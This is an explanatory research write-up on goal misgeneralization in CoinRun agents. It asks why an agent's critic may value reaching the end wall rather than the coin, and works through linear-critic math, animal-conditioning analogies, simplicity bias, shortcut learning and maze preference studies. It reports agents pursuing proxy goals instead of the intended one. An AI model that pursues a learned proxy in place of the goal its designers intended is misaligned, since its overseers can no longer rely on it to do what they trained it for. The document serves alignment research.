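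Hilton's other main objection was to how the researchers chose patterns. They had used the moved-coin levels both to select the most important patterns and to compute the attributions. If the coin pattern still affected the output, but less than before, it might have been left off the list. He suggested selecting the patterns on ordinary levels and then measuring them on moved-coin levels. The later experiments don't need this correction, because they use average outputs and pixel gradients, which don't require selecting patterns.

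He also warned against reading too much into the sample images for each pattern. The method shows the images with the strongest response, so a pattern that gives coins only a little weight may still have coins in most of its samples. This caution weakens the evidence from the mixed patterns of 2021, but it too doesn't apply to the 2022 results.

Hilton's question of why a coin can lose its influence in an unfamiliar place remains open. The early layers may no longer detect the coin, or the later layers may detect it but give it no weight. Hilton suspected a mixture of the two. There is some reason to suspect the first, at least in his network, because coins never appeared in the left half of its training images. The 950-image comparison can't distinguish these explanations because it measures only the final output.

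Even with the objections answered, the two critics may really differ. Hilton and colleagues used a small network of five convolutional layers, without the shortcut connections that Langosco and colleagues kept, and trained it for much longer on a game with speed markers. Any of these differences might have made the coin more useful to one critic than to the other. The weights of the older network are public, so an easy way to check would be to compare its outputs on images with and without a coin.

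### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No one appears to have published a replication of the critic measurements as of October 2026. There is better evidence for the agent's behaviour. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) used the same pair of environments and shows an agent jumping over a coin mid-level and continuing right. But it scored its agents by whether they reached the coin and how often they asked for help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) likewise scored policies by the reward they collected under the true goal and under the proxy.

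The largest recent experiment on how goals generalise also relied on behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The CoinRun agent ran through the wall, which is a reason not to infer the outputs of these agents' critics from which object they reached first.

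*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied attribution methods to CoinRun agents, including one trained with PPO, but on only 10 levels. When Hilton and colleagues trained a network on 100 levels, its critic's output rose smoothly towards the end of a level, as if it had memorised the number of steps left, and the patterns they found focused on irrelevant background objects. With so few levels, a critic may be able to predict reward without using the coin or the wall.

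In the closest recent work, *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a PPO agent on a fast version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft. The agent can mine a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. They made four versions of each game state they tested, varying only whether a diamond was present and whether the agent had the pickaxe. They left out states in which the agent already had the materials to make the pickaxe, since it could then make one and mine the diamond. The critic gave its highest output to the version with both the diamond and the pickaxe in 95.61 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected from a random ordering.

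This critic was therefore responding to whether the diamond could be collected, and not just to its presence. But a Crafter agent can find a diamond before it has the pickaxe, so its training can separate a diamond's presence from whether it can be collected, whereas ordinary CoinRun levels always keep the coin at the end. Crafter rewards each achievement only once, and the agent has no memory of what it has achieved, so the critic apparently used the items the agent carried as a proxy for how much reward was left. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late states, the late inventory lowered the critic's output in both kinds of state for 89.1 per cent of episode pairs. These percentages count how often the outputs came in the expected order, regardless of how large the differences were.

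## Which of two coinciding features does gradient descent favour?

Gradient descent favours the feature that gives the network the stronger signal, regardless of which one the environment rewards. In the simplest critic, both features get a share of the value, though the shares can be very unequal. In deeper networks, one feature can get almost all of the value.

### How a linear critic divides the value

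Take a critic whose output is a weighted sum of two features that always appear together. The end of the level has strength $a_1$, the coin has strength $a_2$, and the return is always $R$. Strength here means the size of the number that reaches the critic's weight. The output is

$$V = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2$$

With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(R - V)^2$ and a learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes each weight by

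$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(R - V)\,a_i$$

Both weights learn from the same error, $R - V$, so their changes are in the ratio $a_1 : a_2$ at every step. If they start at zero they keep that ratio, which means $w_i = c\,a_i$ for some number $c$. Learning stops when $V = R$, and that gives $c = R/(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$. Each feature then contributes

$$w_i a_i = R\,\frac{a_i^2}{a_1^2 + a_2^2}$$

The strengths are squared because a stronger feature gets a larger weight, and that weight then multiplies a larger input.

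Suppose the end has strength 3, the coin has strength 1, and the return is 10. The weights settle at 3 and 1, so the end contributes 9 to the value and the coin contributes 1. If we then separate the two features, the critic outputs 9 for an end without a coin and 1 for a coin elsewhere. Calling either feature the critic's "goal" would be wrong, since it has learned a mixture of both.

Bootstrapping doesn't alter the split between the two features, because it replaces $R - V$ with the temporal-difference residual, which both weights still share. Even if the targets drift as the policy improves, the split stays the same as long as the two features' strengths keep the same ratio in every state.

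The starting weights affect the result. Gradient descent can only move the weights along the direction $(a_1, a_2)$, so any part of the starting weights perpendicular to that direction stays unchanged. If the coin's weight starts at 1 instead of 0, the final contributions are 8.1 and 1.9. Starting from zero gives the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which a slight penalty on large weights would also select. That sum is 10 for weights of 3 and 1, but 100 for a critic that uses only the coin, because the coin's weight would have to be 10.

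The split also depends on the optimiser. PPO implementations usually use Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. This cancels the constant factor of 3 between the two gradients in this example, so both weights grow equally and stop at 2.5. The end still contributes more, 7.5 to the coin's 2.5, but each feature's share is now proportional to its strength rather than its strength squared.

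One possible reason the end of a level would be a stronger feature than a coin is its size. If the wall fills nine tiles of the picture and the coin fills one, and each tile has its own weight and the same brightness, the squared brightnesses sum to 9 for the wall and 1 for the coin, which reproduces the 9 to 1 split. If the network instead applies one shared detector to every tile and adds up the results, as convolutional networks can, the wall's strength is 9 and the coin's is 1, so the ratio of their squares is 81 to 1.

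### The same rule in animal conditioning

Psychologists studied this competition long before anyone trained a deep critic. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a cue such as a light predicts an outcome such as food or a shock. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 describes how the associative strength $V_X$ of a cue $X$ changes on each trial. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, a memoir of the period, gives the rule as

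$$\Delta V_X = \beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_i V_i\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength that the outcome can support, $\beta$ is a learning rate, and the sum runs over all the cues present. The sum was the new part. Earlier models computed a separate error for each cue, which in the CoinRun example would take both features to 10 and the total to 20.

Multiplying the linear critic's weight change by $a_i$ recovers this rule. The contribution $w_i a_i$ changes by $\eta\,a_i^2\,(R - V)$, so the squared strength acts as the cue's salience, which the fuller version of the model includes as a separate factor. *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions* (2020) describes the Rescorla–Wagner rule as effectively identical to the Widrow–Hoff rule, the engineers' name for this kind of update. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto later extended the Rescorla–Wagner rule to predictions that change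 from moment to moment by replacing $\lambda$ with $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, which gave temporal-difference learning.

Overshadowing is the closest match to CoinRun. The experimenter presents two cues together from the start, then tests each alone. Each evokes a weaker response than if it had been trained alone, and a weak cue may evoke almost none. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) reproduced the effect in a recurrent network, which learned the whole association across the two cues combined, though neither reached its full level. In the linear critic, a coin trained alone would reach 10, but it reaches 1 when trained together with the end of the level.

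Leon Kamin's blocking experiments of the late 1960s added an order of events. An animal first learns that cue A predicts the outcome. The experimenter then adds cue B, so that A and B appear together before the same outcome. B gains little strength, even though the outcome follows it every time, because A already predicts the outcome and leaves no error to learn from. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) works this out exactly for two simple learning rules. Under a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a cue whenever it occurs with the outcome, there is no blocking at all. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule with equally salient cues, $p$ earlier trials with A reduce what B learns by the fraction

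$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^{p}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Eight trials at a rate of 0.1 block 57 per cent of the learning, and at a rate of 0.5 they block more than 99 per cent.

CoinRun has no separate first phase, but a network can produce one by forming one detector sooner than the other. Suppose the critic already gets 8 of its 10 points from the wall when a usable coin detector appears. Only 2 points of error remain, and with strengths of 3 and 1 the coin gets a tenth of them. It ends up with 0.2 instead of 1. (In the maze agents of Brown and Young, features learned early likewise inhibited the value of features added later.)

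Researchers disagree about how reliable blocking is in animals. A group led by Maes reported 15 failures to replicate it. In *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, Seraganian (2022) responds that these failures may reflect the salience of the cues, repeated test trials and reliance on a single control procedure. *PALMS* (2026), which simulates several conditioning models, also found an apparent reduction in blocking when the added cue was more salient. The linear critic's blocking follows from its update rule, so it does not depend on these findings.

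### Relative validity, where the analogy breaks

Allan Wagner and colleagues (1968) tested how animals respond to a cue that accompanies the outcome only some of the time. Two groups of animals received the compounds AX and BX equally often. In the correlated group, the outcome always followed AX and never followed BX. In the uncorrelated group, it followed each compound half the time. X therefore preceded the outcome on half its trials in both groups, but it evoked a much weaker response in the correlated group, where A was a better predictor.

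It is tempting to conclude that a critic would also shift credit from a mediocre predictor to a good one. The linear critic does so only in part. If the outcome is worth 10, all cues are equally strong and the weights start at zero, it converges to these contributions:

| Group | A | B | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 6.7 | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Uncorrelated | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

A has a much higher value when it is the better predictor, but X has the same value in both groups. In the correlated group, the critic fits every trial exactly and still gives X a third of the value, which a negative weight on B cancels on trials with B. The Rescorla–Wagner model can produce the animals' result if it learns faster on trials with the outcome than on trials without it, an asymmetry that a critic's squared error lacks. If the first rate is twice the second, X reaches 4.4 in the uncorrelated group and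 3.3 in the correlated one.

Even with unequal rates, the model can't explain some results. *The fate of redundant cues* reports experiments in which the outcome followed cue A alone and the compounds AX and BY, but not CY. The model predicts that A blocks X completely while Y keeps some strength, but the animals responded more to X than to Y. The experiments also found the relative-validity effect, and the model can't produce both effects with any pair of rates.

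So animal data are a poor guide to what a critic will learn. There is better evidence for the shared error itself. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment in which Rescorla trained animals on two cues separately, then presented the cues together with the same outcome. The animals then responded less to each cue, as they should if they had been expecting the sum of what the two cues predicted.

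### A second layer can make the split extreme

The linear critic has its features ready-made, but a deep network has to build them, and this can make the competition much less even. Suppose each feature passes through two weights in a row, $u_i$ and $v_i$, so that it contributes $u_i v_i a_i$. The gradient for each weight now includes the other weight as a factor. Small weights therefore grow slowly at first and faster as they get larger. If all the weights start at a small value $\epsilon$, then

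$$u_i v_i = \epsilon^2\, e^{2 a_i S}$$

where $S$ is the error accumulated so far, multiplied by the learning rate. Strength is now in the exponent. With strengths of 3 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the contributions reach a total of 10 when the end carries 9.997 and the coin 0.003. Starting at 0.1 gives about 9.93 and 0.07.

*Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) calls this tendency greedy dynamics, in which layered linear networks first learn the features most correlated with the target. But the extreme split depends on each feature having its own channel. If the first layer can mix the two features freely and starts with very small weights, it learns the combination $3 \times \text{end} + 1 \times \text{coin}$ as a single unit, and the split returns to 9 to 1. A convolutional network with separate detectors for walls and coins seems closer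 to the case with separate channels, though nobody appears to have measured this in a CoinRun critic.

### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence for an extreme split in real networks. They built classification tasks in which several features each predicted the label perfectly but differed in simplicity. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary using it alone could separate the classes with fewer straight pieces. A linear feature needs one piece, and a "5-slab" feature, in which the classes alternate across five bands, needs four.

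Networks trained on one linear feature and many 5-slab features relied only on the linear one. Shuffling the linear feature's values across examples reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling the values of all the slab features, even when there were 249 of them, changed neither the accuracy nor the distribution of the networks' raw outputs. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100 per cent accuracy using the slab features, so the slab features weren't too hard to learn.

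The image version stacked a handwritten digit (zero or one) on top of a photograph (a car or a truck), and the two always indicated the same class. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone. One of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained only on photographs.

Networks could rely on a simple feature even when it predicted the label less well than more complex ones. In another task, the linear feature was 95 per cent predictive and every 7-slab feature was 100 per cent predictive. The trained networks scored between 94 and 95 per cent on test data, and shuffling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't help.

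Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and $d - 2$ inputs of pure noise. After training, the weights on the linear feature are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the slab feature, which have barely moved from their starting values. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is on the correct side of the boundary by a fixed margin.

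Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, pointed out that these tasks were artificial. They attributed this to the lack of a general definition of a feature, and gave a rigorous one for networks with one hidden layer. More recent work supports the basic finding and clarifies its limits. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies data that contain both a simple spurious feature and a signal that the network can recover only by combining inputs. The spurious feature competes with the signal and eventually suppresses it.

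Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both the length of the rule and the length of the corrections for its errors. They predict that more data can move a network from a simple shortcut to a complex feature, but only when the longer rule shortens the corrections by more than it adds in length. Networks trained on their semi-synthetic benchmark behaved as predicted. When the two features coincide perfectly, using the complex one never reduces errors, so on this account training on more ordinary CoinRun levels would never make a network switch to it.

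The preference can change with the training method and the activation function. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks on the stacked digits and photographs using a modified form of gradient descent that works in rounds. The photograph's class was much easier to recover from the middle layers of networks from late rounds than from early ones. On a harder test of image features, though, ensembles trained this way did not appear to improve on ordinary ensembles. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces the bias partly to the ReLU, the activation function in most image networks, and presents a way to learn replacements suited to particular datasets.

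Shah's measure of simplicity is hard to apply to a coin and a wall, because both are local patterns and neither obviously needs more cuts than the other. The measure also assumes a boundary between classes, which a critic doesn't draw.

### Gradient starvation

A second explanation concerns the error signal. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases where frequent features use up the gradient that rarer ones need. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed this into a theory for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. On an example that the network classifies correctly with a score of $m$, the gradient is proportional to

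$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

At $m = 0$ this is 0.5, and at $m = 5$ it is below 0.007. Once one feature has raised the scores, there is almost no gradient left for learning the others.

They illustrate this by training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points in two dimensions. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network used only one coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and the Adam optimiser made no difference. Penalising the size of the network's outputs restored the curved boundary, because it stopped the dominant feature from pushing those outputs so high.

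Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger reduces the trained network's response to $j$. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens with two coupled features of unequal strength under cross-entropy. The linear critic behaves similarly, because the coin's contribution, $R a_2^2/(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$, falls as $a_1$ grows. But their theorem doesn't transfer to the critic, because they define a feature as a pattern of variation across the training examples, and two features that always coincide form only one such pattern.

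Squared error also treats separate patterns differently. For a very wide network, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give a standard result about how the error shrinks. Split the error into separate patterns across the training examples, and let $E_i(t)$ be the part that lies in pattern $i$ after training for a time $t$. Then

$$E_i(t) = E_i(0)\,e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

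where $\lambda_i$ measures how readily the network learns that pattern. Each part shrinks at its own rate, whatever happens to the others. A weak pattern is slow to learn, but a strong one doesn't stop it. So a squared-error critic would eventually learn any difference between coin and wall that appeared in its data, whereas a classifier's gradient might run out first. On ordinary levels there is next to no difference to learn.

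Lim and colleagues also show that shortcuts can dominate under squared error for a separate reason. In a linear network trained on clustered data, the output at a cluster's centre depends on the cluster's share of the data and how scattered its points are. Suppose two clusters have centres at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions, a variance of 0.1, and 95 and 5 per cent of the data. The outputs at their centres then have magnitudes of about 0.90 and 0.33, when both should be 1. With no scatter, both would be correct. They conclude that the preference for wide margins in classification, a common explanation for shortcuts, can't be the only cause.

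### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that earlier work had often confused. Predictivity is how often a feature alone indicates the correct label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input. They generated data from two hidden features and varied each property independently. They made a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger number, and less available by first passing it through layers of a random network.

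The core feature was 90 per cent predictive. Networks favoured the other feature when it was equally predictive but more available, and if its advantage in availability was large enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. In one such example, the available feature was 64 times as strong as the core feature but only 85 per cent predictive, and the bias was larger in networks with more layers. The bias score compared each network with the statistically best classifier, so it didn't count reliance that the data justified.

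Their image experiment is closer to CoinRun. Each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, and the size of each shape set its availability. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, favoured the larger shape when both were equally predictive. At an availability ratio of 4, it did so even when that shape was less predictive. An end wall covers many more pixels than a coin, which suggests that the wall is more available, though the coin's colour and outline could offset some of that advantage.

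They find linear models relatively unbiased by availability, and they prove that a linear network has no such bias. This seems to contradict the linear critic above, which gives the stronger feature 90 per cent of the value. The experiments are easy to reconcile with that split. Their features were noisy, so each had information that the other lacked, and there was a single best way to combine them. A linear model that trains for long enough finds that combination, and doubling a feature only halves its weight. When two features coincide perfectly, there is no single best combination, so the split depends on their strength.

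The proof requires a closer look. It measures bias by rescaling a feature and checking whether the shape of the learned function changes, after adjusting for its overall size. In the approximation they use, a linear network can learn only one function of the input, so its shape can't change and the measured bias is zero. But that one function divides its output in proportion to $a_i^2 \mu_i^2$, where $\mu_i$ increases with the feature's predictivity. With equal predictivity and strengths of 3 and 1, this is the 9 to 1 split again. For networks with ReLU units their measure does detect a bias, and its size depends on

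$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

When the features are equally predictive, the more available one always wins.

Availability is hard to measure outside an artificial dataset. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which applies the same two notions to another family of tasks, lists several competing definitions of a simple feature. A feature may be simple because its boundary has few pieces, because it varies slowly across the input, or because a linear readout can recover it from an untrained network. The last definition would be practical for CoinRun. One could fit one linear readout for the coin and another for the end wall on an untrained critic, then use their relative accuracy to predict which feature the critic will favour.

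### From class labels to values

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, which only need to put an input on the correct side of a boundary, whereas a critic must output a number that rises as the agent gets closer to the coin. A feature that shows only whether the end is in view could separate high-value states from low-value ones, but it couldn't represent this gradual rise. Distance to the wall and distance to the coin both could, so this requirement doesn't favour either.

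Shortcuts do occur in regression. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, trained a classifier to identify digits and a regression network to estimate the angle of a rotated "2". In both training sets, each background colour usually appeared with a certain range of digits or angles. When a colour appeared with a target outside its usual range, the classifier tended either to succeed or to fail outright, while the regression network's error grew smoothly with distance from that range. A critic's value estimates might therefore be slightly or badly wrong when the coin is moved, and a count of failures would not show the size of the error.

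Tuning for accuracy on data like the training data doesn't remove the shortcut either. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty that gives the lowest error on such data leaves the predictor partly dependent on the spurious feature, because that feature helps it predict the target there.

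If the linear rule applied to the CoinRun critic, and the end of the level were three times as strong a feature as the coin, the coin would account for a tenth of the critic's value at the end of a level. The 950-image comparison by Langosco and colleagues would probably have revealed an effect that large, and they found none. If that comparison could detect anything above about 2 per cent of the critic's range, the linear rule could explain the result only if the end of the level were at least seven times as strong as the coin. In a network with two layers and separate channels, a ratio of 3 to 1 would be more than enough.

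## Are there reasons specific to value learning for the critic to find the coin?

Two reasons are plausible, but neither clearly favours the coin over the end of the level. The reward arrives when the character touches the coin, and the coin looks the same in every level while the scenery changes. But most of the rise in value happens before the coin comes into view, and the end wall is larger than the coin. These arguments are conjectures, since no one appears to have tested them separately on a critic, but simple calculations show how much each could matter.

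### The coin is what the character touches

The character touches the coin at the moment of reward, but the critic's training data doesn't identify the coin as the cause. Each training example is just a picture and a target number. The last picture before the touch contains both the coin and the wall, and the gradient changes every weight that affects the output for that picture. There is no value estimate for the moment of contact, because the episode ends there.

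The timing of the reward matters early in training. While the critic's outputs are near zero, touching the coin produces a residual of about 10, which raises the targets of the last few dozen states far more than earlier ones. The critic therefore first learns to give high values to states near the end of the level. This favours whatever is visible there over terrain from earlier in the level, but it doesn't favour the coin over the wall beside it.

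This effect also fades. Once the critic outputs 9.9 just before the touch, the remaining error is only 0.1, while an unexpected death mid-level still produces an error of several points.

### The coin looks the same in every level

The coin's consistent appearance is a better argument that the critic will find it. A network gets a learning signal in every level for a cue that always looks the same, but it may have to learn several versions of a cue whose appearance varies.

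The linear critic shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the end wall comes in $k$ equally common styles, each with its own weight, while the coin has a single weight. Let the wall's strength be $a_1$ and the coin's $a_2$. If all the weights start at zero, the coin's share of the value after training is

$$\frac{k\,a_2^2}{k\,a_2^2 + a_1^2}$$

The factor $k$ appears because the coin's weight changes in every level, while each wall weight changes only in levels of its own style. With strengths of 3 for the wall and 1 for the coin, the coin gets 10 per cent of the value if there is one style of wall, 40 per cent if there are six, and half if there are nine. In principle, varying the wall styles could shift a critic from the wall to the coin even if the two always appeared together in training.

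The assumption that each style needs its own weight is weak, because walls with different textures still share a long vertical edge, and a convolutional network can learn one detector for it. This would bring the effective number of styles close to one. If the ratio of squared strengths were 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, there would have to be 81 unrelated wall styles for the coin to reach half.

Langosco and colleagues trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, which weren't varied enough for the coin to have a detectable effect on the critic. But they didn't vary the end wall's appearance on its own. One could test the argument directly by giving the wall a new texture in every training level and leaving the coin unchanged.

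The coin's small size does not help the critic find it. A compact object marks a precise position, which is useful for estimating distance, but the edge of a wall marks one just as precisely. In the experiments on availability, classifier networks tended to favour the larger of two equally predictive shapes.

### Most of the rise in value comes before the coin is visible

The value of a state changes throughout a level, so a cue that tracks progress could reduce the critic's error everywhere, while the coin can help only once it is on screen. Suppose a level takes 300 steps, the agent is certain to finish, and the coin is visible for the last 30 steps. With a discount of 0.999, the value is 7.4 at the start, 9.7 when the coin appears, and about 10 at the end. Nearly nine-tenths of the rise comes before the coin is visible. If a progress cue still worked on the last screen, the critic would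 have little error left to reduce by using the coin.

However, CoinRun may not offer such a cue, because a single picture has no progress bar and the agent has no memory. A critic can memorise how many steps remain if it trains on few levels, but this is harder with 100,000. Over 200 million training steps, the critic would average 2,000 steps per level, or about ten attempts if each takes 200 steps.

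The argument also doesn't favour the wall over the coin, because the wall too is visible only near the end and usually appears slightly later than the coin. The argument instead favours distance travelled, but the test in which the agent could run through the end wall is evidence against a critic that tracks distance alone.

Langosco and colleagues suggest a related reason for agents to learn proxies. A proxy may be denser than the true reward, meaning that the agent has more frequent opportunities to achieve it. They illustrate this with a maze game in which the agent is rewarded for opening chests and needs a key for each one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half the keys were useless.

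A proxy's density could plausibly explain why an actor prefers it, but this explanation applies poorly to a critic. The critic gets a target for every state, however rare the reward is, so it doesn't need a denser proxy to get a training signal.

### Values require more information than actions

Raileanu and Fergus (2021) point out in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that accurate value estimates require level-specific features as well as the information an optimal policy needs. For instance, two CoinRun levels could begin with the same gap and obstacles, so that the best action in both is to jump right. If one level takes 100 steps to finish and the other 400, their starting values are 9.0 and 6.7. A critic that can't tell the two opening images apart does best by predicting the average, about 7.9. To do better, it has to find a detail that identifies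 the level, such as the background.

Their main concern is that when the actor and critic share a network, as they do in CoinRun, the critic's need for level-specific features can make the policy generalise less well to new levels.

This could explain why the CoinRun actor and critic behaved differently at the permeable wall. A policy of moving right and avoiding obstacles chooses good actions in most states, but it doesn't predict how much reward is left. To do that, the critic needs features that distinguish states by their value, such as closeness to the end wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases. The wall test doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that they have similar biases but learn different features because they have different things to learn.

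The critic's need for extra features makes it more likely to use something the actor ignores, but that could equally be a background pattern instead of the coin. The coin looks the same in every level, so it can't identify a particular one, and when it is on screen, the wall is usually visible too and provides the same information.

### Correlations created by the agent's habits

An agent can also create correlations through its own behaviour, which Suau and others call policy confounding. For example, a sign at the start of a corridor might show whether the reward is in the upper or the lower branch. Once the agent has learned to follow the sign, it enters the upper branch only when the reward is there. Its critic can then predict the reward from the agent's position alone. A critic that does this will give the upper branch a high value even if someone places the agent there when the sign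 points to the lower one.

In CoinRun, the level generator creates the main correlation between the coin and the wall, and no policy can change it. But as the policy improves, the critic could see fewer of the unusual frames in which the coin and the wall give slightly different information. An untrained agent moves erratically and may occasionally jump over the coin and hit the wall above it, while a trained agent usually runs straight into the coin.

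These frames probably wouldn't disappear completely, because Langosco and colleagues used an entropy bonus, a small term in the actor's objective that encourages somewhat random choices. No one appears to have counted how often the frames occur at different stages of training, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Do agents prefer colour or shape?

Two experiments directly tested which features an agent prefers after training that did not distinguish between them. Both used PPO agents in mazes, but their conclusions about colour and shape appear to be opposite.

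Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They placed the line at random, so the agent could not rely on a fixed location and had to use the object's appearance. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour, in 89 per cent of 102 cases (95 per cent interval roughly 82 to 94 per cent).

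The count left out cases where the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The paper doesn't mention excluding the opposite case, where the gem blocks the way to the line. The mazes have only one route between any two squares, so some choices of the gem may have been unavoidable. This could inflate the 89 per cent figure but is unlikely to account for such a large preference.

Brown and Young ran a much larger study, with 298 agents. Their training objects combined three colours with four shapes. They trained some agents on one object and others on two in succession, for 3 million steps per object, and included distractor objects in some of the mazes. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The test objects included one colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to pursue.

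The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although training had never required them to rank these objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three-quarters of an agent's comparisons, then used the scores to predict the rest. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the held-out comparisons that were not near-ties.

Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour, though there were exceptions. This finding comes from 12 agents, one for each combination of colour and shape, each trained on a single object without distractors and with only one random seed. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

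The exceptions make the disagreement with the yellow-gem result less puzzling. Langosco and colleagues tested one colour against one shape. A bright yellow could be easier to detect than a thin diagonal line, even if most shapes have more influence than most colours.

Resolution may also matter. Brown and Young drew each object in a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Whole Procgen pictures are 64 by 64 pixels, so in a maze 15 squares wide, each object would be about four pixels across. At that size, colour is preserved better than shape. The two studies also used different convolutional networks and very different amounts of training, and no one appears to have varied these factors one at a time.

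Both studies measured policies, not critics. In Brown and Young's agents, the actor and the critic were each a single linear layer on top of the same 512 features. The CoinRun result suggests that the two layers might weight those features very differently. Recording the critic's output for each pair of objects would have taken little extra work and would have shown whether the critics shared the actors' preferences.

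### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from the objects it was trained on. The model gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of its two features' values. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability that the agent reaches $a$ first is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b}}$$

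The 1 in the denominator allows for episodes in which the agent reaches neither object.

The model then simulates how training changes these values. Without distractors, training on a goal object $g$ raises its value to a fixed level $1/\tau$, about 1.43 in the fitted model. Each feature $f$ changes by

$$\Delta v_f = \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_g\right)\frac{K_{fg}}{K_{gg}}$$

where $v_g$ is the goal's value before training. The number $K_{fg}$ measures how strongly training on the goal affects feature $f$, and $K_{gg}$ is the sum of this number over the goal's own two features. The linear critic follows the same rule, with the return in place of $1/\tau$ and squared feature strengths in place of $K$. Features with a larger $K$ gain more value from the same training, as in overshadowing.

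The table applies Brown and Young's fitted parameters to three training histories.

| Training history | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Red diamonds | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Red crosses | −0.2 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Training on red crosses alone gives the cross shape a value of 1.6. If the agent trains on red diamonds first, the cross reaches only 0.3, because red already has a positive value and the remaining prediction error is smaller. Red becomes more valuable, and diamonds keep most of their value although they no longer earn a reward. In the real agents, early preferences also persisted, shared features became stronger, and new features gained less value.

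The table also shows a limit of the model. After training on red diamonds, the model gives red and diamond similar values, but the actual agent strongly preferred red.

The model identified the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of comparisons, excluding near-ties. A version that used only the last training stage did so in 77.28 per cent. When Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figures fell to 79.03 and 71.69 per cent. A version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well as the full model, so order had a real but fairly small effect across the whole set of agents.

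These results make it more plausible that an early wall detector could block a later coin detector in the critic. But the model describes choices between objects, so applying it to the critic would require new measurements of how strongly value training affects each feature.

### Is it useful to predict which proxy an agent will learn?

Researchers disagree about whether predicting these preferences would help. Hubinger argues in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* that knowing which proxies models tend to use would help researchers find ways to steer them towards the intended goal. In a 2019 follow-up post, he guessed that models would favour proxies that are easy to optimise and simple to describe in terms of the models' input.

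Rohin Shah, who had proposed a similar experiment and was later first author of the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, was sceptical in a comment on that post. He argued that there are so many possible objectives that ordinary training will almost inevitably produce a wrong one, and that knowing which wrong ones to expect isn't very helpful. That knowledge might in theory guide a search for the objective inside the network, but he didn't expect this to work. He preferred to look for particular situations in which a model pursues the wrong thing, though he thought studying the biases would probably produce some unexpected insights.

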